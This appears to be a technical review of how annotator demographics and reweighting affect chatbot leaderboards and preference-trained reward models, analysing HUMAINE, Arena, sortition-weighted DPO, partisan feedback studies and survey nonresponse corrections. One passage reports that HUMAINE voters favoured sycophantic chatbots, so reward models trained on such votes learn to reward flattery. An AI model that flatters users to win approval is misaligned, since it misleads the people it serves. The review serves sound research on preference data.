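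Weighting by ethnicity can change ratings more. White people are one of HUMAINE's four US ethnic groups but about 61% of the Americans in those groups. If a chatbot wins 45% of its comparisons among White people and 55% in each of the other groups, its average is 52.5% when the groups are weighted equally and 48.9% with census weights. But ethnic groups disagreed less than age groups did, so the largest changes in weights probably affected the ratings least. A developer whose annotators are nearly all under 35 would see a much larger effect from weighting by age.

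### What HUMAINE's method assumes

The adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics are added together. Like raking, this requires only separate totals for each trait, but it misses any effect specific to a combination of traits. Neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from another source. Petrova and colleagues used tie rates to test the assumption that the effects add together. They found that combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates between groups, depending on the country and the pair of traits.

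The deviations behind these percentages were small. In the US none exceeded 2 points, and the standard error of a tie rate in the smallest group, which had 170 people, is about 2 points. The largest UK deviation was 8.5 points, but one of the groups in that comparison had only 26 people, which would give a standard error of about 6 points. The main issue is whether preferences are additive, and tie rates can't show that, because two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite chatbots.

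HUMAINE also averages a model's scores across groups rather than its chances of winning, but this barely changes the result when groups differ by this much. If half the population chooses A 65% of the time and the other half 45%, the average chance is 55.0%, while averaging the scores and then converting to a chance gives 55.2%.

A more serious concern is who joins Prolific. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares two samples of US adults who answered the same survey in late 2024. One was a Prolific "Representative Sample" of 1,510 people. The other drew 1,099 people from Ipsos and similar panels, with quotas that also covered education and income.

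| Raw share of sample | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Not religious | 36% | 22% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |

After census weighting, the samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Demographics and experience with AI explained less than 8% of the gap between the samples on two of six summary measures of attitudes to AI. On the other four, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

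The Ipsos sample also came from volunteer panels, so the comparison doesn't establish which sample is closer to the truth. It also covers attitudes to AI, not choices between chatbots. With more than 1,000 people in each sample, even modest differences are statistically significant. But people who have talked to a chatbot might well judge one differently from people who never have. HUMAINE's weights do not include education or experience with AI, and Petrova and colleagues list education among the traits they would like to add.

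Participants chose their own topics, so age groups might rank chatbots differently partly because they asked about different things. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells demographically stratified recruitment and so benefits if developers believe they need it.

The company's more recent findings only partly serve that interest. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 chatbots and 23,707 people, with data up to June 2026. It concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in judging style, such as whether someone's answers on the four qualities all agree with their overall choice. The figure does not measure variation in which chatbot people prefer.

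In the same data, DeepSeek's chatbots and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific notes that this is compatible with the 1% figure, because small differences in individual preferences can still move a group's average.

On the most common pairings, the share of people choosing a given chatbot differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between judging styles. But a correction cannot use style in place of demographics, because Prolific infers style from the same answers that record the choice. A developer would have to get the target population to rate chatbots to learn how common each style is there. Prolific is now giving past participants psychological questionnaires to see whether anything measurable before people rate chatbots predicts how they judge.

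### Leaderboards that split their voters

Arena weights votes only to offset how often each pair of chatbots appeared. Its public data has no voter identities or demographics, so researchers have used the language of the prompt as a stand-in. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rankings by language and task to about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 chatbots. The top five chatbots in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking blends groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

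Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of decisive votes are offset by an opposite vote on the same pair (the abstract says nearly two thirds). That would happen if the less popular chatbot in each pair got 36% of the votes, even if every group of voters split in the same proportions. The separate rankings predict votes much better than the overall ranking does, but the researchers tested them on the votes used to fit them, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 chatbots. A ranking with nearly as many scores as votes will fit those votes well whether or not the group has distinctive tastes. Language groups produced more decisive rankings than random groups of votes, which is better evidence that language matters, provided the random groups were equally small.

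Language also affects the quality of the answers. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that people writing in other languages preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking much more often than people writing in English did. Those people may have different tastes, or Gemini's answers in their languages may have been better.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method for developers who do not know the right population shares. It lets some fraction of the weight move between groups, then picks the chatbot, or mix of chatbots each used with some probability, that does best under the least favorable shares. On the pooled Arena votes, the standard version picks Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The version that protects the worst-served of four language groups picks a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. With HUMAINE's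 votes divided by ethnic group, protecting the worst-served group also raised its win rate and modestly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups. This approach aims to protect a population's least satisfied members rather than to represent the population, but it also shows developers whether their choice depends on shares they cannot measure.

SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data-labeling company Scale AI, has more data on its voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) states that 89% have a college degree and 7% are 55 or older. According to Scale AI's announcement, ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among younger users, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among users over 50. The technical report describes no population weights. Weighting Showdown's voters to match US adults by age alone, using the census shares above, would give each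 voter aged 55 or older a weight of about 5 and cut the effective sample size to about 41% of the actual size.

Showdown instead controls for differences in the responses' length, formatting and loading time, which moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. These controls serve a different purpose from population weights, which are meant to make a ranking represent the public. If the public prefers longer answers, a representative ranking should reflect that.

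### From a ranking to a reward model

A weighted leaderboard estimates an average preference between chatbots. It helps people choose between finished products and can help developers decide which traits to record. It is weaker evidence about a reward model, because two populations could give every chatbot the same win rate and still disagree about many responses if their disagreements canceled out.

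In HUMAINE, a preference for sycophancy barely affected the chatbot ranking, but a reward model trained on the same votes would learn to reward it. Prolific used a language model to score how sycophantic each chatbot was in each conversation. After controlling for the overall strength of the two chatbots, an increase of one standard deviation in relative sycophancy raised the odds of winning by 12%. Yet a ranking that removed the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary one, because the most sycophantic chatbots were already near the bottom. Similarly, a change in the mix of annotators could alter what a reward model learns without changing the leaderboard.

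The reverse can also happen, because small differences in rating can become large differences in rank when chatbots are closely matched. Moondra and colleagues report that in May 2026 only 50 points on Arena's rating scale separated the first chatbot from the fiftieth. With a 50-point gap, the higher-rated chatbot wins about 57% of the time, although Moondra and colleagues give 53%. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, or roughly seven places at that average spacing. A chatbot could therefore move several places in a group's ranking even if its average reward gap over its rivals changed by only a few hundredths.

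Researchers need the text of the responses, the votes and the voters' traits to find out how population weights change a reward model. Prolific has published HUMAINE's votes but withholds the conversations, partly to stop developers from tuning chatbots to the benchmark. Outsiders can therefore recompute the ranking for another population but cannot train a reward model on the responses. PRISM's public data includes the conversations and the participants' traits.

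## Training on reweighted or representative preference data

Sana and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of a demographic correction in training. They trained copies of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, on comparisons from PRISM and changed only whose choices counted and by how much. They used DPO, which does not train a separate reward model.

### Choosing annotators by lottery

The method is based on sortition, the practice of choosing members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. The organizers set quotas, such as how many members should be over 65 or have no degree. Many different panels can meet the same quotas, so an algorithm assigns a probability to each of these panels and then draws one. Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the smallest chance of selection in the pool as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. People with the same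 recorded traits have the same chance of selection.

The quotas covered seven traits and aimed to match US adults. For the Hard Panel, Sana and colleagues used the resulting lottery to draw one panel of 145 people and trained only on those people's 5,737 comparisons. The panel's makeup was within 4.4 percentage points of every target. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 people and weighted each by their chance of selection in the lottery.

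Survey researchers usually weight people by the inverse of their chance of selection, to undo a selection that has already happened. Here the lottery is the correction, so people it is more likely to pick should count for more. Suppose a pool has 800 people from group 1 and 200 from group 2, and the quotas call for 50 of each. Each person in group 1 has a 6.25% chance of selection, and each person in group 2 has a 25% chance. This one-to-four ratio matches the post-stratification weights calculated earlier for an 80/20 pool. When the quotas cover several traits, they fix only the totals for each trait separately, as raking does.

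Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Let L_i be the average loss on person i's comparisons, π_i that person's chance of selection, and k the size of the panel. The loss for a particular panel is the sum of L_i over its members, divided by k. Person i is in the panel with probability π_i, so

average Hard loss = (1/k) Σ π_i L_i

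where the sum now runs over the whole pool. The chances of selection add up to k, so this is a weighted average of everyone's losses with weights π_i, which is the definition of the Soft loss.

### Results on publicly drafted principles

To judge the models, Sana and colleagues used a list of 75 principles for AI behavior from a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues. About 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, had proposed rules online and cast 38,252 votes on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. Each model answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers five times, with their order shuffled.

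The table shows results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. A model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat. The number of passes is calculated from the published training settings.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average passes over the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
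| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 0 | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Soft Panel model beat the unweighted model 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time.

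The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of representative data grows with model size. The Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training did rise with size, from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076 on the score in the table, but the Hard Panel's lead did not rise steadily (0.49, 0.56 and 0.53). The evidence comes from only three models, and the largest belongs to a different Llama release from the other two.

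### Why the single panel did so well

Matching the traits of US adults can't be the main reason for the Hard Panel's success, because the Soft Panel has the same demographic target and did much worse. Against the unweighted model, the Soft Panel won 52% of its comparisons, while the Hard Panel won nearly 62%.

One possible explanation is chance in who was selected. The proof is about an average over many panels, and the Hard Panel is only one. Even when a panel of 145 people meets the right quotas, its members can have unusual tastes. On a question that splits the public evenly, the share of a random group of this size that takes one side typically differs from 50% by about 4 percentage points. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between questions and rankings, not between panels or training runs.

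Repetition could also explain the ranking of the five models. Every model received 3,538 training updates, so those trained on smaller datasets made many more passes through their data. The ranking follows the number of passes, except for a small gap between the two models that made two passes each. All five started from versions of Llama that Meta had not yet trained for conversation, so a model that absorbed more from its data may just have become a better chatbot.

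Sana and colleagues checked the size of the updates and found that training had changed the Hard Panel model's parameters by 0.275% and the unweighted model's by 0.240%. They retrained on the Hard Panel and the US sample with fewer steps until the changes were about the same size as for the other models. The ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over unweighted training fell only from 0.53 to 0.50, so update size is an unlikely explanation for the lead. Repetition could still explain it, because retraining on the Hard Panel still took about 12 passes over the data.

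The Soft Panel may also have had less effect than it should have, because the training code divided by the total weight in each small batch of comparisons to keep updates at a similar scale. This cancels part of the weighting in small batches and would cancel all of it in a batch of one. The proof assumes no such rescaling.

Even the Soft Panel's small lead is hard to attribute to demographics. Soft training gave each person equal influence before applying the demographic weights, whereas the unweighted baseline counted every comparison equally. PRISM participants were all asked for the same number of conversations, so this difference may not have mattered much, but it could still have affected a 2-point lead. The judge, GPT-5.2, also slightly favored length, ranking the longer of two responses higher 53.7% of the time. Its five rankings for each question mostly agreed, but this shows only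 that its judgments were consistent.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK, yet the panel did better on American principles than PRISM's own US sample. This is also odd if representing Americans was what mattered. The quotas might explain it, since they included education and religion, while PRISM matched its US sample only on age, ethnicity and gender. But the additional passes over the panel's data, or the equal influence given to each member, could also be the reason.

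The test may be poor at detecting demographic effects. The principles came from a public vote, so many of them probably have broad support, and the mix of annotators matters only where groups disagree. A model could therefore score well by following popular principles more competently, without matching public opinion more closely on divisive issues.

Several comparisons would separate these explanations:

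- Train on many panels from the same lottery to see how much the result depends on the draw.
- Train on random groups of 145 PRISM participants, with the same settings as the Hard Panel. If they did equally well, the quotas would not be the reason for its success.
- Stop the Hard Panel's training after two passes, or about 350 updates.
- Give everyone in the full dataset equal influence but no demographic weight. The Soft Panel's lead over this model would be due to demographics.
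- Match a panel to a different country's adults and judge it on the same American principles. It should do worse if the target population matters.
- Ask a fresh sample of US adults to choose between the models' answers to questions on which the public is divided.

The version of the work for ICML 2026, retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and tests of panel size and weighting functions. It describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel gave the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where using a single panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. Both schemes have the same demographic target on average, so the difference between datasets probably reflects the quality and quantity of the data. Discarding 90% of comparisons worked on PRISM, but a developer should be wary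 of assuming it will work on other data.

### Models trained on different groups

Training a separate model on each of two groups should produce larger differences than reweighting a mixed annotator pool, because it replaces the whole pool. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested such models using ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

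Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' feedback gave scores 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than training on conservatives', and training on White raters' feedback gave scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black raters'. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the data, going from 80% men to an even split would lower toxicity by about 1 point.

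How the ratings were processed often mattered more than whose ratings were used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority vote for each response reduced it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. A developer who weights annotators carefully and then takes a majority vote could therefore lose more from the vote than they gain from the weighting.

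The scores do not show how well each model served its group. The study did not ask members of each group which model they preferred. Conservatives had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower. This can happen because a group's tendency to give high ratings cancels out when its ratings of different responses are compared. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may also be closer to liberals'.

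The groups also did not rate exactly the same responses. Each response had about three ratings, so many were rated by only one of the two groups being compared, and some of the differences between models may come from the responses rather than the raters. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment data would allow a cleaner experiment because many of its prompts have at least ten annotators each. Its median annotator also completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

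Political differences can have a larger effect when researchers choose questions that divide the parties. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) used Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys to simulate two audiences, one 90% Democratic and the other 90% Republican. The researchers trained a copy of the same model on each audience's feedback and tested both copies on 160 new questions with large partisan gaps.

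The two copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions when the base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% with GPT-OSS-20B and 12% with Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, since the study has no pairs of models trained separately on the same audience. But in all five runs with each base model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. For any one base model, chance alone would produce five out of five about 3% of the time.

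In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population, which is closer to the change that reweighting would make. They ran the experiment once, on a model with half a billion parameters.

| Feedback from the whole population | Difference in the audiences' Democratic share | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
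| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 3.8% |

The middle column is calculated from the design. A 20-point difference is realistic for an annotator pool, and it changed about one answer in ten. Judging from the last row, some of those answers would probably have changed anyway. The questions were chosen for their partisan gaps, so the proportion would be much smaller across ordinary requests.

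The effect also depended on how intensively the researchers trained the models. With a gentler procedure, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. This makes the Hard Panel result harder to interpret, because repeated passes might improve a model's general ability, but they might also give the panel's own preferences more influence. Training the Soft Panel model for as many passes would help show which happened.

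Whether a correction carries over to unfamiliar prompts matters just as much for a reward model. When Törnberg and colleagues left a whole policy area out of training, the Qwen copies still differed there in the expected political direction. The Mistral copies did so mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the GPT-OSS results varied with the topic and the wording of the prompt. Reweighting annotators on one subject could therefore change the model's behavior on others, and the developer would have to test by how much. Törnberg and colleagues simulated the feedback from survey answers, which probably makes partisan preferences easier to learn than from real comparisons of chatbot responses.

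Changing the annotators' country has a similarly small effect. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries from a survey with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They matched each country's mix of sex, age and education, then used language models to turn each person's answers into pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This method needs no annotator pool, but it relies on language models to extend a survey answer to a realistic conversation.

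They then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama for five countries and compared them with a different survey of national values. The average error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In a blind test, people from India, Brazil and Japan picked the trained model's response over the original model's as more typical of their country's values 66% of the time. The result for Brazil alone, 58%, was not statistically significant.

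However, the five trained models were much more alike than the five countries, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' values. Training directly on the preferred responses instead of using DPO raised this to 30%, so the data contained differences that were lost in DPO training. Some of the models' improvement may also come from a shift that would have helped with any of these countries. Agarwal and colleagues could check this by scoring each model against the other countries' values, such as the model for India against the values of Japan. If 18% is typical, even correct weights will move a model only part of the way toward the target population.

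Some researchers train reward models for separate groups. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. This model is expected to follow the majority, so *PAFO* continues training a copy on the minority's data. The minority's model can learn what the groups share from the larger dataset. To estimate the whole population's preferences, a developer would still have to combine the groups' predictions in the right proportions. The method of combining them also matters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which used PRISM data and simulated annotators, found that both the makeup of a jury and its voting rule could substantially change the outcome, especially when its members disagreed.

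### Whose opinions finished reward models favor

Researchers can compare a reward model's scores with public opinion even when the developer does not disclose who its annotators were. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys. The method scores each possible answer to a question, converts the scores into percentages as the Bradley-Terry model does for two responses, and measures how far these percentages are from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

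The reward models' scores were closest on average to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. It was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less consistent for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

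If reward models simply copied their annotators, one would expect a different ranking, since the annotator pools with published demographics were mostly well educated. But a weakness in the measure could produce this ranking by itself. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would always appear closer to groups whose members disagree more. On a question with two answers, it would be 10 points from a group that splits 60/40 and 40 points from a group that splits 90/10, although it favors neither group's opinion.

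The published pattern is consistent with this. People who identified with neither major party and people with incomes under $30,000 ranked well, while groups with more extreme political views ranked poorly. Comparing each group with a model that has no opinions would show how much of the ranking remains. Without that comparison, the audit is weak evidence about whose opinions reward models favor, and developers should not use it to choose which annotators to give more weight.

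Other audits test whether a reward model's scores differ by demographic group. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares average rewards across groups and finds significant differences in all eight reward models it tested. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes only the demographic details in a prompt and finds that a recent Skywork reward model gives the same response a higher score if the prompt describes a White or male person.

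These differences are hard to interpret, because a bonus that applies equally to every response to a prompt cancels out in training. The study of prompt changes also found that the reward model gives a bonus to content tailored to the demographic details in the prompt. This bonus does not cancel, so it would teach a chatbot to answer different people differently. Changing the mix of annotators might remove it, but only if it came from their choices.

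### How much comes from the base model

Part of a reward model's behavior comes from the language model it is built on, which already favors some kinds of text, rather than from annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

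Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same contrast in the language models before any training on preference data. In earlier work, they had attributed more than a quarter of the variance in differences between reward models' word rankings to the choice of base model.

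To rule out differences in the preference data, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, larger datasets reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Another research team's reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

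One-word answers to abstract questions are unusual in preference data, so this test may exaggerate the base model's influence on ordinary conversations. Comparisons of recipes or code provide little information about whether freedom is greater than love. But the same problem applies to any topic that the comparisons barely cover. A reward model still has to score responses on those topics, and reweighting can't add information that no annotator supplied.

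The base model's influence does not invalidate a demographic correction, because the corrected and uncorrected models would start from the same base model. But the two models will probably differ less than the two groups of people do, particularly if the dataset is small. The Hard Panel has 5,737 comparisons, fewer than half as many as the smallest dataset that Christian and colleagues used. Weighting the full dataset leaves more data to counteract the base model, although highly unequal weights would reduce that advantage.

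Developers could compare the effects of demographic weights and the base model by training reward models with and without the weights on two different base models. If changing the base model altered the scores on contested prompts more than adding the weights did, developers would have reason to choose the base model at least as carefully as the annotators.

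## What weighting by demographics cannot repair

Demographic weights give each recorded group the right amount of influence, but they don't fix three other problems. Annotators can differ from people with the same demographic traits who never annotate. Some of their answers may not reflect stable preferences. And when annotators write their own prompts, different groups may be judging responses to different prompts.

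### How large a hidden difference would reverse a result

Suppose that, after weighting, 53% of people appear to prefer response A to response B. This estimate relies on ignorability within cells. Now suppose that people who never annotate are 4 points less favorable to A than annotators with the same recorded traits. If annotators make up a fraction f of the population, the true percentage is

53 − 4 × (1 − f)

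A thousand annotators are about 0.0004% of American adults, so the estimate is off by nearly the full 4 points. The true share preferring A is then 49%, and most people prefer B. If half the population had annotated, the true share would be 51%, and most people would still prefer A.

A developer can at least use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to change a conclusion. Within a single cell, the reward gap learned from annotators equals the true gap plus the log of a participation ratio, which is how many times as likely A's supporters are to become annotators as B's supporters. The table shows the ratio that would turn each result into a tie.

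| Corrected share preferring A | Reward gap | Hidden difference that means a tie | Participation ratio that means a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 3 points | 1.13 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 5 points | 1.22 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 10 points | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 25 points | 3.00 |

The 53% result reverses if A's supporters are over 13% more likely than B's to become annotators. The weighted opt-in polls that Pew checked were still off by at least 6 points on average. An error that large would be enough to reverse either of the first two rows. A developer should treat results that close as undecided, no matter how many annotators there are.

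*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* shows that when a developer has recorded a trait for its annotators but doesn't know how common the trait is in the population, that distribution is the only unknown in the analysis. In the earlier comparison of survey panels, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Suppose that 64% of annotators have done so and choose A 56% of the time, while the rest choose it 48% of the time. The average is 53%. It falls to 50.3% if the population resembles the Ipsos sample, and below 50% if fewer than 25% of people have talked to a robot or AI. If nobody recorded the trait, the developer has to assume values for both how unbalanced the trait remains after weighting and how closely that imbalance follows preferences.

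Dunbar and Linn describe an approach by the statistician Donald Rubin that turns such assumptions into a wider margin of error. Suppose the 53% has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer ignores hidden differences, the probability that most people prefer A is about 93%. If the developer thinks the hidden difference could be in either direction, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability drops to 71%.

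### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a way to estimate the hidden difference instead of assuming it. His model has one equation for participation and one for the outcome:

a person takes part if a + bZ + u > 0

preference for A = c + dX + e

Z contains whatever is known to affect participation, X contains the traits that affect preferences, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded. If u and e are correlated, the people who take part have unusual values of e, which biases the average. When both are normally distributed, the bias for someone with probability p of taking part is proportional to

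λ = φ(z) / p

where φ is the height of the normal curve and z is the point with a share p of the curve below it. The value of λ is 1.75 when p is 10%, 0.80 when p is 50%, and close to zero when nearly everyone takes part. A person who joins against the odds probably has some unrecorded reason for joining.

The researcher first estimates p from data on people who took part and people who did not, then adds λ to the regression that predicts preferences. Setting λ to zero gives an estimate for the whole population.

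Suppose a company randomly offers some of its users a small payment for comparing responses and others a large one. Of those offered the small payment, 10% accept, and they choose A 56% of the time. Of those offered the large payment, 40% accept, and they choose A 53% of the time. The values of λ are 1.75 and 0.97, so each unit of λ adds about 3.8 points. Removing the remaining 0.97 units gives an estimate of 49.3%. (A full analysis would use a version of the model for yes/no outcomes.)

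The payment is an instrument here because it affects whether people take part but not which response they prefer. The estimate still extrapolates to the 60% of users who would refuse the large payment. If support for A fell in a straight line from the most willing person to the least willing, the same data would imply 47%. Most annotator pools contain far less than 1% of the target population, so they would require much more extrapolation.

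Dunbar and Linn tested Heckman's two-step method on simulated data in which the true regression slope was 0.60. With the top half of people selected, the method raised the estimated slope from 0.53 to 0.60. With only the top tenth selected, it raised the estimate from 0.41 to 0.72, with a standard error of 0.24. The selection term was not clearly different from zero in either case, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded that selection didn't matter. They also cite simulations from 1984 in which the two-step method failed where correction was most needed.

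### Randomized invitations and recorded refusals

A Norwegian survey made it possible to test Heckman's model on real people. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021, *Selection in Surveys*). Participation was 46% among people offered no prize and 52% among those with the best chance of winning. Official registers recorded employment for everyone invited, whether or not they answered.

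Before the country's lockdown, 57% of the population had jobs, compared with 63% of participants who were offered no prize and 68% of those offered the best chance of winning one. The larger incentive raised both participation and bias. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling left substantial errors, and in the high-incentive group it increased the error in the rate of job loss from 2.1 percentage points to 4.6.

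Heckman's model estimated employment at 83%, much further from the truth than the raw answers. Most of the people whom the prize persuaded to take part had jobs, and the model assumed that nonparticipants were even more likely to have them. But people who responded only after a reminder were less likely to have jobs than those who responded promptly. Dutz and colleagues conclude that some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never seen it, and that the two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Their model, which separates the groups, came closer to the register figures.

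The same distinction probably applies to annotation. Someone who sees the job and finds the pay too low may differ greatly from someone who never visits the platform. If a company logs who opened its invitation and who declined, it can at least study the two groups separately.

Randomization can also reveal bias that varies between groups. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) analyzes a 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an Ipsos panel. Half were randomly assigned to get political questions directly, and 61% answered them. The others could first choose between politics, sports, movies and health, and only 22% answered the political questions. Ordinary weighting put the share of people certain to vote at 75%. Correcting for the link between willingness to answer and intention to vote lowered this to about 57%, which is closer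 to typical midterm turnout.

The correction lowered estimated Republican support for the 2017 tax cut from 64% to 48% and raised the estimated share of Democrats who opposed athletes kneeling during the national anthem from 20% to 36%. People who were eager to answer apparently held more partisan views than others in their own party. If the same is true of annotators, a reward model with separate scores for each party will exaggerate the disagreement between the parties, even if the party weights are correct.

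Bailey's method assumes that the instrument affects people with different opinions in the same way. A payment that appealed mainly to A's supporters would bias its estimate. The instrument must also change participation substantially. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) found that randomly varying features such as an advance postcard and the length of the survey's title made no clear difference to response, so it used records of repeated contact attempts instead. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) similarly extrapolates from the difference between early and late respondents to people who never respond. A developer could record how many invitations each annotator needed, but the Norwegian survey shows that late respondents may not resemble people who refuse.

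A small random sample is a simpler check. The developer would still train on the large annotator pool but also pay randomly chosen members of the target population to judge some of the same pairs. If 625 of them judged a pair, the standard error would be 2 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point hidden difference but too large to confirm that a 53% result reflects a true majority.

For random sampling to work, most of the people chosen would have to take part. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two small surveys that used random sampling. The median error was 1 percentage point in the American survey and 16 points in the Indian one, probably because of nonresponse that weighting on a few demographics did not correct.

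### Answers that are not stable preferences

A person may give an answer without having a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research from the 1960s in which people answered the same political questions very differently a few months apart. They looked for similar behavior in PRISM and in the harm ratings from *PLURIHARMS*.

One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical response from the same chatbot differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion. These cases show that non-attitudes occur, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Only 65 of the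 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings in their main count for PRISM involve the same response to the same prompt, and people can reasonably rate different responses differently.

For the harm ratings, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

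A low ratio is supposed to mean that the annotator applies a steady standard. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators probably changes the majority judgment for about 11% of prompts. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Using only the more consistent half of the pool changed the majority judgment for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure of almost 19% seems to add the two results together (28 of 150). The paper also says that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half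 would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

A more serious weakness of the ratio is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates a mild self-harm prompt at 20 and a severe one at 90 may look less consistent than someone who rates both at 100. This could be why the "consistent" annotators seemed stricter. Removing people with high ratios might remove lenient or discerning annotators along with careless ones.

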